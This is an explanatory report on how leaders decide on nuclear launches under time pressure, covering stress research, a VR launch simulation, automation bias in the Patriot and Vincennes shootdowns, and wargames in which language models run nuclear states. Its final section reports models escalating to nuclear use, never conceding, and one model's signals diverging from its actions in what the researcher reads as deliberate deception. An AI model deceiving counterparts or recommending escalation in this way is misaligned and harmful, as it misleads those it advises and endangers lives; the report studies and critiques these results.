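### Judgement under pressure

Stress narrows people's search for alternatives. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Giora Keinan had about a hundred students solve decision problems on a computer. Those who had been led to expect painful electric shocks were more likely to answer before looking at every alternative and searched less systematically.

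People who make urgent decisions for a living also tend to settle on one option quickly, often with good results. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. Most had not compared options. They recognised a familiar type of fire, thought of one course of action, imagined how it would go and went ahead if they saw no problem.

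Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for studying errors of judgement, later agreed that this kind of intuition should be trusted only when the situation follows regular patterns and the person has practised with clear feedback. Fire commanders usually meet both conditions, but presidents meet neither. Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, reports that researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter took part in realistic launch drills. Even officers with long training in warning systems have no experience of a real nuclear attack. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) uses Petrov's false alarm and the Norwegian rocket to argue that standard procedures do not remove psychological factors from such decisions.

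In 1988, the trained crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* held on to a wrong first identification of an aircraft. On 3 July, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, they mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter just after it left an Iranian airport. The ship shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged the remark but fired anyway.

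Leaders also tend to accept options others have prepared, even when they have time to question them. President Harry Truman first received a full briefing on the atomic bomb in April 1945, more than three months before Hiroshima. The memorandum he read assumed that the United States would use the bomb and stated that the target "was always expected to be Japan". Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, finds that this and later documents support historians who think Truman inherited the decision more than he made it. Truman insisted that the final decision had been his.

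The psychologist Paul Slovic (2023) attributes part of the problem to limited attention. He argues that people simplify a hard trade-off by concentrating on the objective that is easiest to defend, which for governments is usually national security. Other considerations, such as foreign lives, then get little weight.

For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic and four colleagues, including the former Strategic Command strike adviser Daniel Post, asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran to test how the menu of strike options affects choices. In one result described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when it was listed beside one that would kill two million, including some who had rejected the smaller strike when it was the only option. Psychologists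 call this the decoy effect. The respondents were members of the public with no crisis deadline, so the study shows that the menu affects choices but not how much it would influence a president.

Group conformity under time pressure is harder to demonstrate. In the 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the tendency of groups to suppress doubts to preserve agreement, citing Kennedy's advisers before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Many of the same people argued openly during the missile crisis eighteen months later, when they had days to talk. Later experiments gave Janis's theory only mixed support. Still, a launch conference would make dissent difficult, because the commander recommends an option at the start and, in Blair's account, the others speak only if asked.

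Much of the research on how people think about nuclear weapons consists of isolated studies. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened more than 18,000 search results. They found 256 suitable articles from after the Cold War, but no coherent research community. The better evidence on stress comes from other fields, and nobody can be sure how well it applies to a nuclear launch.

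### The Nuclear Biscuit experiment

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president. They named it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's codes. They collected data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner 2024) describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations.

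The journalist Julian Borger tried the simulation in December 2021. It begins in the Oval Office, where a siren sounds and a military aide leads the president to an underground situation room. Officials report that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia. The officials have high confidence that the missiles are heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos, and estimate that two million Americans will die. A general from Strategic Command points to a clock, which showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds in Borger's session. The general warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before the clock reaches zero.

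The aide then lays out three options:

- a limited strike on Russian missile silos and major submarine and bomber bases, killing 5 to 15 million Russians
- a full-scale strike on Russia's nuclear forces, killing 10 to 25 million
- a strike that also hits Russia's leadership and war industries, killing 30 to 45 million

The siren sounds until the president orders someone to turn it off. While officials explained the attack to Borger, a Secret Service officer talked about evacuation by helicopter. The national security adviser joined late because he or she was stuck in traffic. When Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, the aides could not rule it out.

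Most participants launched. Kütt told Borger that the great majority had picked one of the three options and that very few had decided not to respond. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two-thirds. That is lower than Kütt's description suggests, but the two accounts may cover different groups of participants. Weiner also found that people focused more on protecting military assets than on human survival, as Slovic's account of attention would predict. Some seemed to choose an option just to end the experience.

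The deadline may not have been responsible for the share who launched, because participants also faced noise, a general urging them to act and a menu that contained only strikes. Weiner later tested the effect of the menu alone in a survey experiment described in Scientific American. More people chose not to launch when the menu included that option than when it offered only strikes with different death tolls. Many of the additional people who declined would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that they had wanted to refuse but had not thought of doing so.

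The results may not apply to presidents, because the participants knew that nobody would die and most had never held high office. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons and which Blair co-founded, also helped to design and pay for the simulation. Its *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* promotes the simulation as a "credible" experience of a launch decision. But if presidents do not rehearse, a policy professional with no practice is a reasonable stand-in. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) archived transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, so other researchers can check their conclusions.

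### Would AI give a leader more time?

Supporters of AI decision support argue that it would relieve this pressure. According to GovCIO Media, Admiral Correll of Strategic Command told an intelligence conference that AI could give leaders earlier warning, and he expects it to improve key decisions without replacing the people who make them. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggests that faster detection might give a president "more time to make a more prudent decision". Vaddi adds that AI could combine intelligence faster than people can, and that even a few minutes "matter a lot".

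The argument depends on four premises:

1. AI tools shorten the processing of a warning.
2. The minutes saved go to deliberation.
3. Better-ordered information improves the choice.
4. Opponents do not respond by moving faster.

AI could shorten some of the processing, but it would probably save little time. Assessment takes three minutes on Blair's schedule, so an instant assessment would raise the time to think from seven minutes to ten at most. Better data analysis would do little to shorten the five minutes it takes to get people on the line or the ten it takes to launch. Still, three more minutes to think would be an increase of more than 40 per cent, and AI might save much more time through strategic warning. If it detected preparations for an attack a day early, the president could gather advisers before any launch and save most of the five minutes needed to get them on the line. However,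 the same alert would also make a later false alarm more convincing.

The minutes saved by faster software would also come early, when the president had only satellite reports. The software cannot bring missiles into radar view any sooner, so a president who waited for a radar report at minute 15 would still have only two minutes to decide. A president could use the earlier minutes to decide in advance what to do if the radars detected nothing, or to order a launch before the radar report arrived.

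Armed forces may prefer to use the saved time to act sooner. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, recommends command systems for "exercising human authority at machine speed". Annett is discussing military operations in general and wants humans directly involved where there is a risk of escalation, but treats speed as an advantage. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement. A government could answer this objection by adopting procedures that reserve the saved minutes for deliberation. Without such a rule, the president might not get them.

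Whether better-organized information improves the choice depends on what the tool presents. Vaddi suggests that AI could recommend options and track which targets had already been destroyed, a task that would overwhelm people in a nuclear war. Kimball worries that machine-generated menus would leave out creative solutions when leaders are under pressure. But today's menus already leave out options, and the survey experiments suggest that a small change could help. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strikes. This would work on paper as well as on a screen, so it supports improving the menus more than it supports using AI.

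Better presentation also cannot supply missing evidence. If a participant in the Nuclear Biscuit asks whether hackers have caused the warning, nobody has the answer, and a clear summary might hide that gap. Pogrebna and Paul, in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, warn that AI support can introduce new biases while promising speed and precision. How far leaders would rely on such a tool depends on how people treat advice from machines.

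The premise about opponents is the hardest to defend. Correll told the same conference that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", which gives every rival a reason to hurry. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes China as investing heavily in AI decision support, partly to help troops identify and respond to a disarming attack faster. If both sides speed up, each may end up with less time than it planned for.

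Supporters can fairly reply that analysing a warning faster inside an American command post does not make missiles reach Moscow or Beijing any sooner. But software that combines sensor data to confirm a launch can also find mobile missile launchers, and Vaddi describes future autonomous weapons that could destroy such launchers with conventional explosives. A state that feared losing its missiles this way would have reason to launch earlier, whatever the purpose of the American system.

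A wargame offers some evidence of how governments might react to this kind of vulnerability. In the International Crisis War Game, described in *Wargames as Data* (2023), experts in nuclear and cyber policy spend three hours acting as a national cabinet in a crisis. The researchers vary the threat of cyberattack on nuclear command systems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports that teams whose own systems were vulnerable had an incentive to automate launches or give commanders launch authority in advance. Confidence in a team's own cyber weapons encouraged more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces, which the study considers the greater danger. But each team plays alone, so the game cannot show how a real opponent would respond.

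### Removing the deadline

The president has to decide by minute 17 only if the missiles in silos are to be launched before they are hit. A government could give up that aim by deciding not to launch on warning, which needs no new equipment but which a frightened president could reverse. It could lower the alert level of its missiles, for example by storing the warheads separately, which would make a quick launch physically impossible. It could also put more of its weapons on submarines and strengthen the communication links to them, so that losing the silos mattered less. If the forces and their command survived, the president would have hours or days to decide, whereas an instant assessment would add three minutes.

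In the simulation, Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining arsenal, to be launched only after missiles had landed and officials had confirmed a real attack. His aides advised him to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he was dead by then. Waiting preserves deterrence only if someone with authority survives and can reach the forces, and Blair saw this as a weakness of the American command system. Kimball nonetheless urges nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

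Opponents of lower alert levels fear a "re-alerting race". In a crisis, each side might hurry to make its missiles ready again, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. Wright (2016), a physicist then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against keeping missiles on high alert, calls this race a myth. The strength of the objection depends on what other nuclear forces each side has. A country with secure submarines gains little by rushing to restore its silo missiles, since it can retaliate without them, but one that relies mostly on land-based missiles has a real reason to hurry. Russia depends on land-based missiles more than the United States does.

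Chris McGuire, a former State Department nuclear expert who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, thinks AI will make it possible to pick out submarines' faint signals from ocean noise, and would not rely on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think such detection is close, but says that even a 10 per cent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. If McGuire is right, AI could weaken the main alternative to launching on warning while giving leaders only minutes more to decide.

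Some nuclear decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war, have no such deadline, but the president has the same sole authority over them. Post argues in NTI's *Risky Business* that sole authority brings little benefit when time is not short, so procedures for these decisions could require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council.

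## How people use a machine's advice

A decision-support system helps only if its users know when to believe it. They can accept bad advice or reject good advice, and a remedy for one error can make the other worse.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. It can lead to errors of commission, such as reporting an attack because a faulty screen shows one, and errors of omission, such as missing an attack because the screen shows nothing. Other ways of using a machine's advice can look similar:

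- Justified trust means relying on a tool as much as its record warrants. An officer who accepts a reliable radar's reading is not biased, even on the day the radar is wrong.
- Complacency means watching a machine too loosely because it usually works.
- Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.
- Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, whether a machine or a person supplies it.

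An officer who expects an attack might believe a false alarm because of confirmation bias, even without automation bias. Experimenters can separate the two biases by giving people the same advice from a machine and from a human.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attribute both automation bias and complacency to the way people divide their attention. People skip their own checks most often when they have a lot else to do, as the participants in a launch conference would.

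### Why experience is a poor guide

People learn how far to trust a tool by seeing when it is right and wrong, but nuclear warning offers few such lessons. At NORAD's estimated rate of two or three computer faults a year, an officer who served for three years would see six to nine false warnings and no real ones. The officer would learn that alarms are usually false, but not whether the system would detect a real attack. Each time the screen showed no attack, it would be right, so the officer might also come to trust a quiet screen too much.

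A very reliable tool can make people less ready for its failures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more reliable tool may still lead to fewer errors overall, because it gives bad advice less often.

Advice about what to do is even harder to learn from, because a leader who follows a recommendation and avoids war never finds out what would have happened otherwise.

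### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot air defence battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

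The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the first error to very broad classification criteria, which programmers had based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado matched these criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft also failed to send the coded reply that identifies it as friendly, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display.

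The crew did check by requesting that reply, and got no answer. But the computer had already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the check added little independent evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British investigators put it at about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory review, gives less than ten seconds. The British investigators thought a delay would probably have prevented the shootdown, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

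Organisational procedures that demanded too much trust in the machine largely explain the Patriot case, and individual automation bias explains only part of it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between these two problems. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

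Hawley reports that a series of earlier tests had shown the Patriot system misclassifying aircraft, but operator training did not include this information and crews practised fixed routines instead. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

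These weaknesses were dangerous because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one in 20,000 flights, but those shootdowns were two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent.

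The board recommended giving operators more control, although it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. More control alone did not solve the problem. When the Army later tested new software and a larger command team, Hawley's colleagues again saw crews shoot down simulated friendly aircraft, and found that the crews had been inadequately trained.

### The *Vincennes* in 1988

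The crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading or ignoring some of the accurate data that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the error from the ship's data tapes.

The airliner sent a civilian identification code throughout its flight, but soon after take-off an operator picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his identification equipment pointed at the airport, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track, but the operator announced an F-14, and others accepted his identification.

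The false reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from a petty officer. The investigators blamed stress and expectation, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". They also considered a simpler explanation, that he had mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was decreasing, for its altitude.

The officer in charge of air defence could have checked the altitude on his console, but he relied on the spoken reports and passed them to the captain as fact. The captain was busy fighting gunboats, did not normally use his own readout and trusted this officer. The ship's large shared displays could not show altitude in real time.

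Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that altitude alone would have settled the question, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. The investigating officer concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's computers.

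Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the result. The official inquiry contradicts this. Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and that people had to make that judgement. The crew therefore had no identification from Aegis to reject, and confirmation bias fits the evidence better than algorithm aversion.

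People elsewhere interpreted the same flight correctly. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two men judged that it was an Iranian pilgrim flight, and the captain decided it was no threat to his ship. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading towards him.

Reformers often propose keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what a machine recommends. In both crews, people already decided whether to fire. The Patriot crew had little independent information and had learned to trust the computer, so their approval was a weak check. On the *Vincennes*, another person's approval would have helped only if that person had looked at the data. A clearer altitude display, which Crowe recommended, might have helped more. Petrov, by contrast, had reasons independent of the machine to doubt the warning on his console.

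### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and France. The Chinese and Russian samples included only urban adults.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

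People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after receiving advice from an AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as reading about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of programming or using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
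| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn argue that beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts judge it better. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding.

The pattern is suggestive, but the percentages measure how often people changed their answers, including when the advice was right and changing was sensible. The estimates for experts are also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

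Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. A leader with no experience of reading warning data might therefore be more likely to accept a machine's assessment than an officer who reads such data every day.

### Cadets, doctors and AI advice

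Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

The cadets were less easily misled than the public. On the easier rounds, they followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the matched public sample did so at nearly the same rate for both.

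The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis was meant to include only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds it used roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore probably counts many people who were right from the start and kept an answer that the AI agreed with. This problem would not explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, because they did better in practice and so probably had more correct first answers for bad advice to overturn.

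It is less clear why the cadets did better. West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may have helped, but the academy also selects its students, and the public took the survey three years earlier. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group people belonged to. The result is encouraging about future officers, but it does not show how much of the difference came from training.

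The adviser in both experiments was an "AI algorithm" that gave a one-word classification. A language model can also give reasons, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that the model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible.

In a 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI, six medical cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, they inserted errors into three of the recommendations. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received unaltered advice. The trial shows that bad advice from a language model can mislead even people trained in AI, but the doctors had more than ten minutes for each case and were working in their own field.

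These three experiments measured how people handle a factual question with a known answer, and none involved a nuclear decision. Answering such a question is more like assessing a warning than choosing whether to retaliate.

### Which remedies work?

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid, alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following the aid when it was wrong) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the aid didn't flag). In nuclear warning, such training might make officers more willing to question an alarm but do little to help them notice an attack the system had missed. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did, so adding a second person to watch the same screen may not help.

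Explanations are an unreliable remedy, because they can make people trust an AI's answer without helping them spot faulty reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks that included judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a later review, which found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is more useful when it gives people something they can check, such as the separate readings from a satellite and a radar.

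Showing people how confident a machine is in its advice has a better record, though a limited one. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The method depends on the confidence figures being correct, which nobody could confirm for a nuclear warning tool.

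Making people judge before they see the machine's answer can also help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of forcing people to think about AI advice on meals. Together, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did but did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective designs least. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered first, yet members of the public still followed wrong advice in nearly a fifth of the easier rounds in which they received it.

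The method also takes time. Warning teams could record their own judgement from the raw data before seeing an AI assessment, but they have only about three minutes to report. Planners could use the method more easily for strategic warning or for decisions about using nuclear weapons first, when there may be hours or days to compare their own judgement with the AI's.

### Advice that arrives second-hand

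A president who never uses an AI tool can still act on its errors after others have accepted them. The *Vincennes* shows how this could happen. Its captain heard a false altitude report from an officer he trusted, who had heard it from someone else. Crowe defended this reliance on subordinates as an absolute necessity, because nobody can double-check every report in battle.

A machine's advice can become more persuasive when staff pass it on. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as well tested. Even participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 24 per cent of the time on that analyst's advice, compared with about 20 per cent on the advice of a well-tested AI. If an officer repeats an AI assessment without saying where it came from, listeners may trust it as much as they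 trust the officer. Unlabelled AI output in intelligence reports, which concerns General Shanahan, could therefore also affect how leaders weigh advice.

Staff can also correct a machine if they examine the evidence separately. Suppose three advisers each have an 8 per cent chance of accepting a wrong classification. If their errors are independent, all three will accept about one wrong classification in 2,000. If one adviser checks the classification and the other two only hear that adviser's summary, all three will accept 8 per cent of wrong classifications. The leader hears three people agree in both cases, and cannot tell from their agreement alone whether they checked the evidence separately.

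On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the false report of a descent, but the inquiry could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. A president in a launch conference would face the same uncertainty with much less opportunity to resolve it. The president would learn more by asking who had looked at the original sensor data, and what each sensor showed, than by asking how many advisers agreed.

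## What language models recommend in simulated crises

If AI advice can reach a leader second-hand and unlabelled, it matters whether that advice favours escalation. Researchers can't test this in a real nuclear crisis, so they have run simulations in which language models control invented states or advise real ones, and recorded what the models chose.

A model's tendency is a pattern in its answers that persists when the question is repeated or reworded. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) attributes a pattern to a model only if it holds under changes that should not matter, such as asking again or reordering the options.

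Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may make a given recommendation at a stable rate rather than every time it is asked. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers to a question. An officer who asks once will probably get a milder recommendation, and five runs would contain no nuclear threat about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A test that asks each question only once can easily miss a recommendation that the model will eventually give to some user.

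### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had language models run eight invented nations at once. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design in detail. Each nation had its own history and objectives, and on each of 14 simulated days it picked from 27 actions. Rivera's team scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. They started some games from a neutral situation and others from an invasion or a cyberattack.

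All five models escalated in some form, in ways the researchers found hard to predict. The nations tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give the kinds of answers its developers prefer. This suggests that such training adds some restraint, although a single model is weak evidence.

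In this design, a language model also wrote the daily summary of events that every nation responded to. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that in such games a model's wording determines both what a state attempts and what happens in the simulated world. An alarming summary could therefore cause escalation even if the models playing the nations were cautious.

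In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame that simulated a crisis between the United States and China and offered no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Shrivastava and colleagues, also in 2024, ran military crisis simulations and found that rewording a prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but researchers are still working on the same problems.

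### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence*, published by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in February 2026, is the most detailed record of language models in a simulated nuclear crisis. It reports a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had the larger nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

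On every turn, each model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action and gave its confidence in the forecast.
3. It declared an intention, called a signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal.

Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", ranging from complete surrender through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw a description of each action but not the number Payne had given it. Once a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would raise it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

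The table shows how often each model reached four levels. Each model filled 14 places in the tournament, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent represents a single case.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
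| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high. Payne's ladder places a threat to destroy cities above the use of a tactical weapon, and the count appears to include every rung from tactical use upwards. A model that threatened cities without firing anything would then count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions only three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the error is probably small.

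The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight conceding actions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of their moves. After 268 actions at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Payne also found what looked like deliberate deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the nuclear range it usually did more than it had announced. Payne interprets this as building trust and then exploiting it. The design limits that interpretation, because the opponent saw each signal only after the turn, together with the action. A false signal could therefore affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about that turn's move.

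### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played in open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. It lost every open-ended game against another model and won 75 per cent of the games with deadlines. If the type of game made no difference and the results were independent, a split in nuclear use this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000.

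Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that could still be crossed when defeat was certain, but concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The deadline also may not have caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines usually had higher stakes. In one, the model was told that hesitation meant "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, it was warned of a plot to overthrow the government and advised that "all options must be considered". A model that followed these briefings closely would have escalated even without a deadline.

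The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a scenario about mining rights, in which neither state's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games in this scenario and won both. But the briefing awarded the whole concession to whichever state held more territory at turn 15, so a state that was behind at the deadline would get none of it. The result fits the narrower claim that GPT-5.2 escalated when restraint meant certain loss.

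GPT-5.2 was involved in two simulated all-out nuclear wars but chose neither. In one game it chose a final warning before a strategic strike, and in the other it chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The game's random accidents escalated both actions to all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which it did once, by the fourth turn of a game in which both sides feared a first strike.

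The simulated accidents are artificial, but the risk they represent is realistic. Advice to stop one step short of all-out war is safe only if orders are followed, equipment works and the enemy responds as expected. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how easily equipment can fail.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring favoured escalation. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. A side that conceded would usually lose ground, and neither side scored anything for avoiding a war. The game counted mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so one side could launch alone and win.

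The rules also rewarded first use in a less obvious way. Until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat. After the first use, such a threat had its full effect on territory. Payne wanted to model the idea that these threats become credible only through action, but the rule gave the models a reason to cross the nuclear threshold. Human players who noticed these rules might have crossed it too.

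The scoring cannot explain all the differences between the models, however. GPT-5.2 played the open-ended games under the same rules as Claude but held back while it was losing. When it played itself in the game over alliance leadership, neither side went further in 40 turns than stating that it was considering nuclear weapons.

A smaller experiment also suggests that the objective given to the models contributes to escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players simulate a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players set their own agendas and avoided war, and they avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

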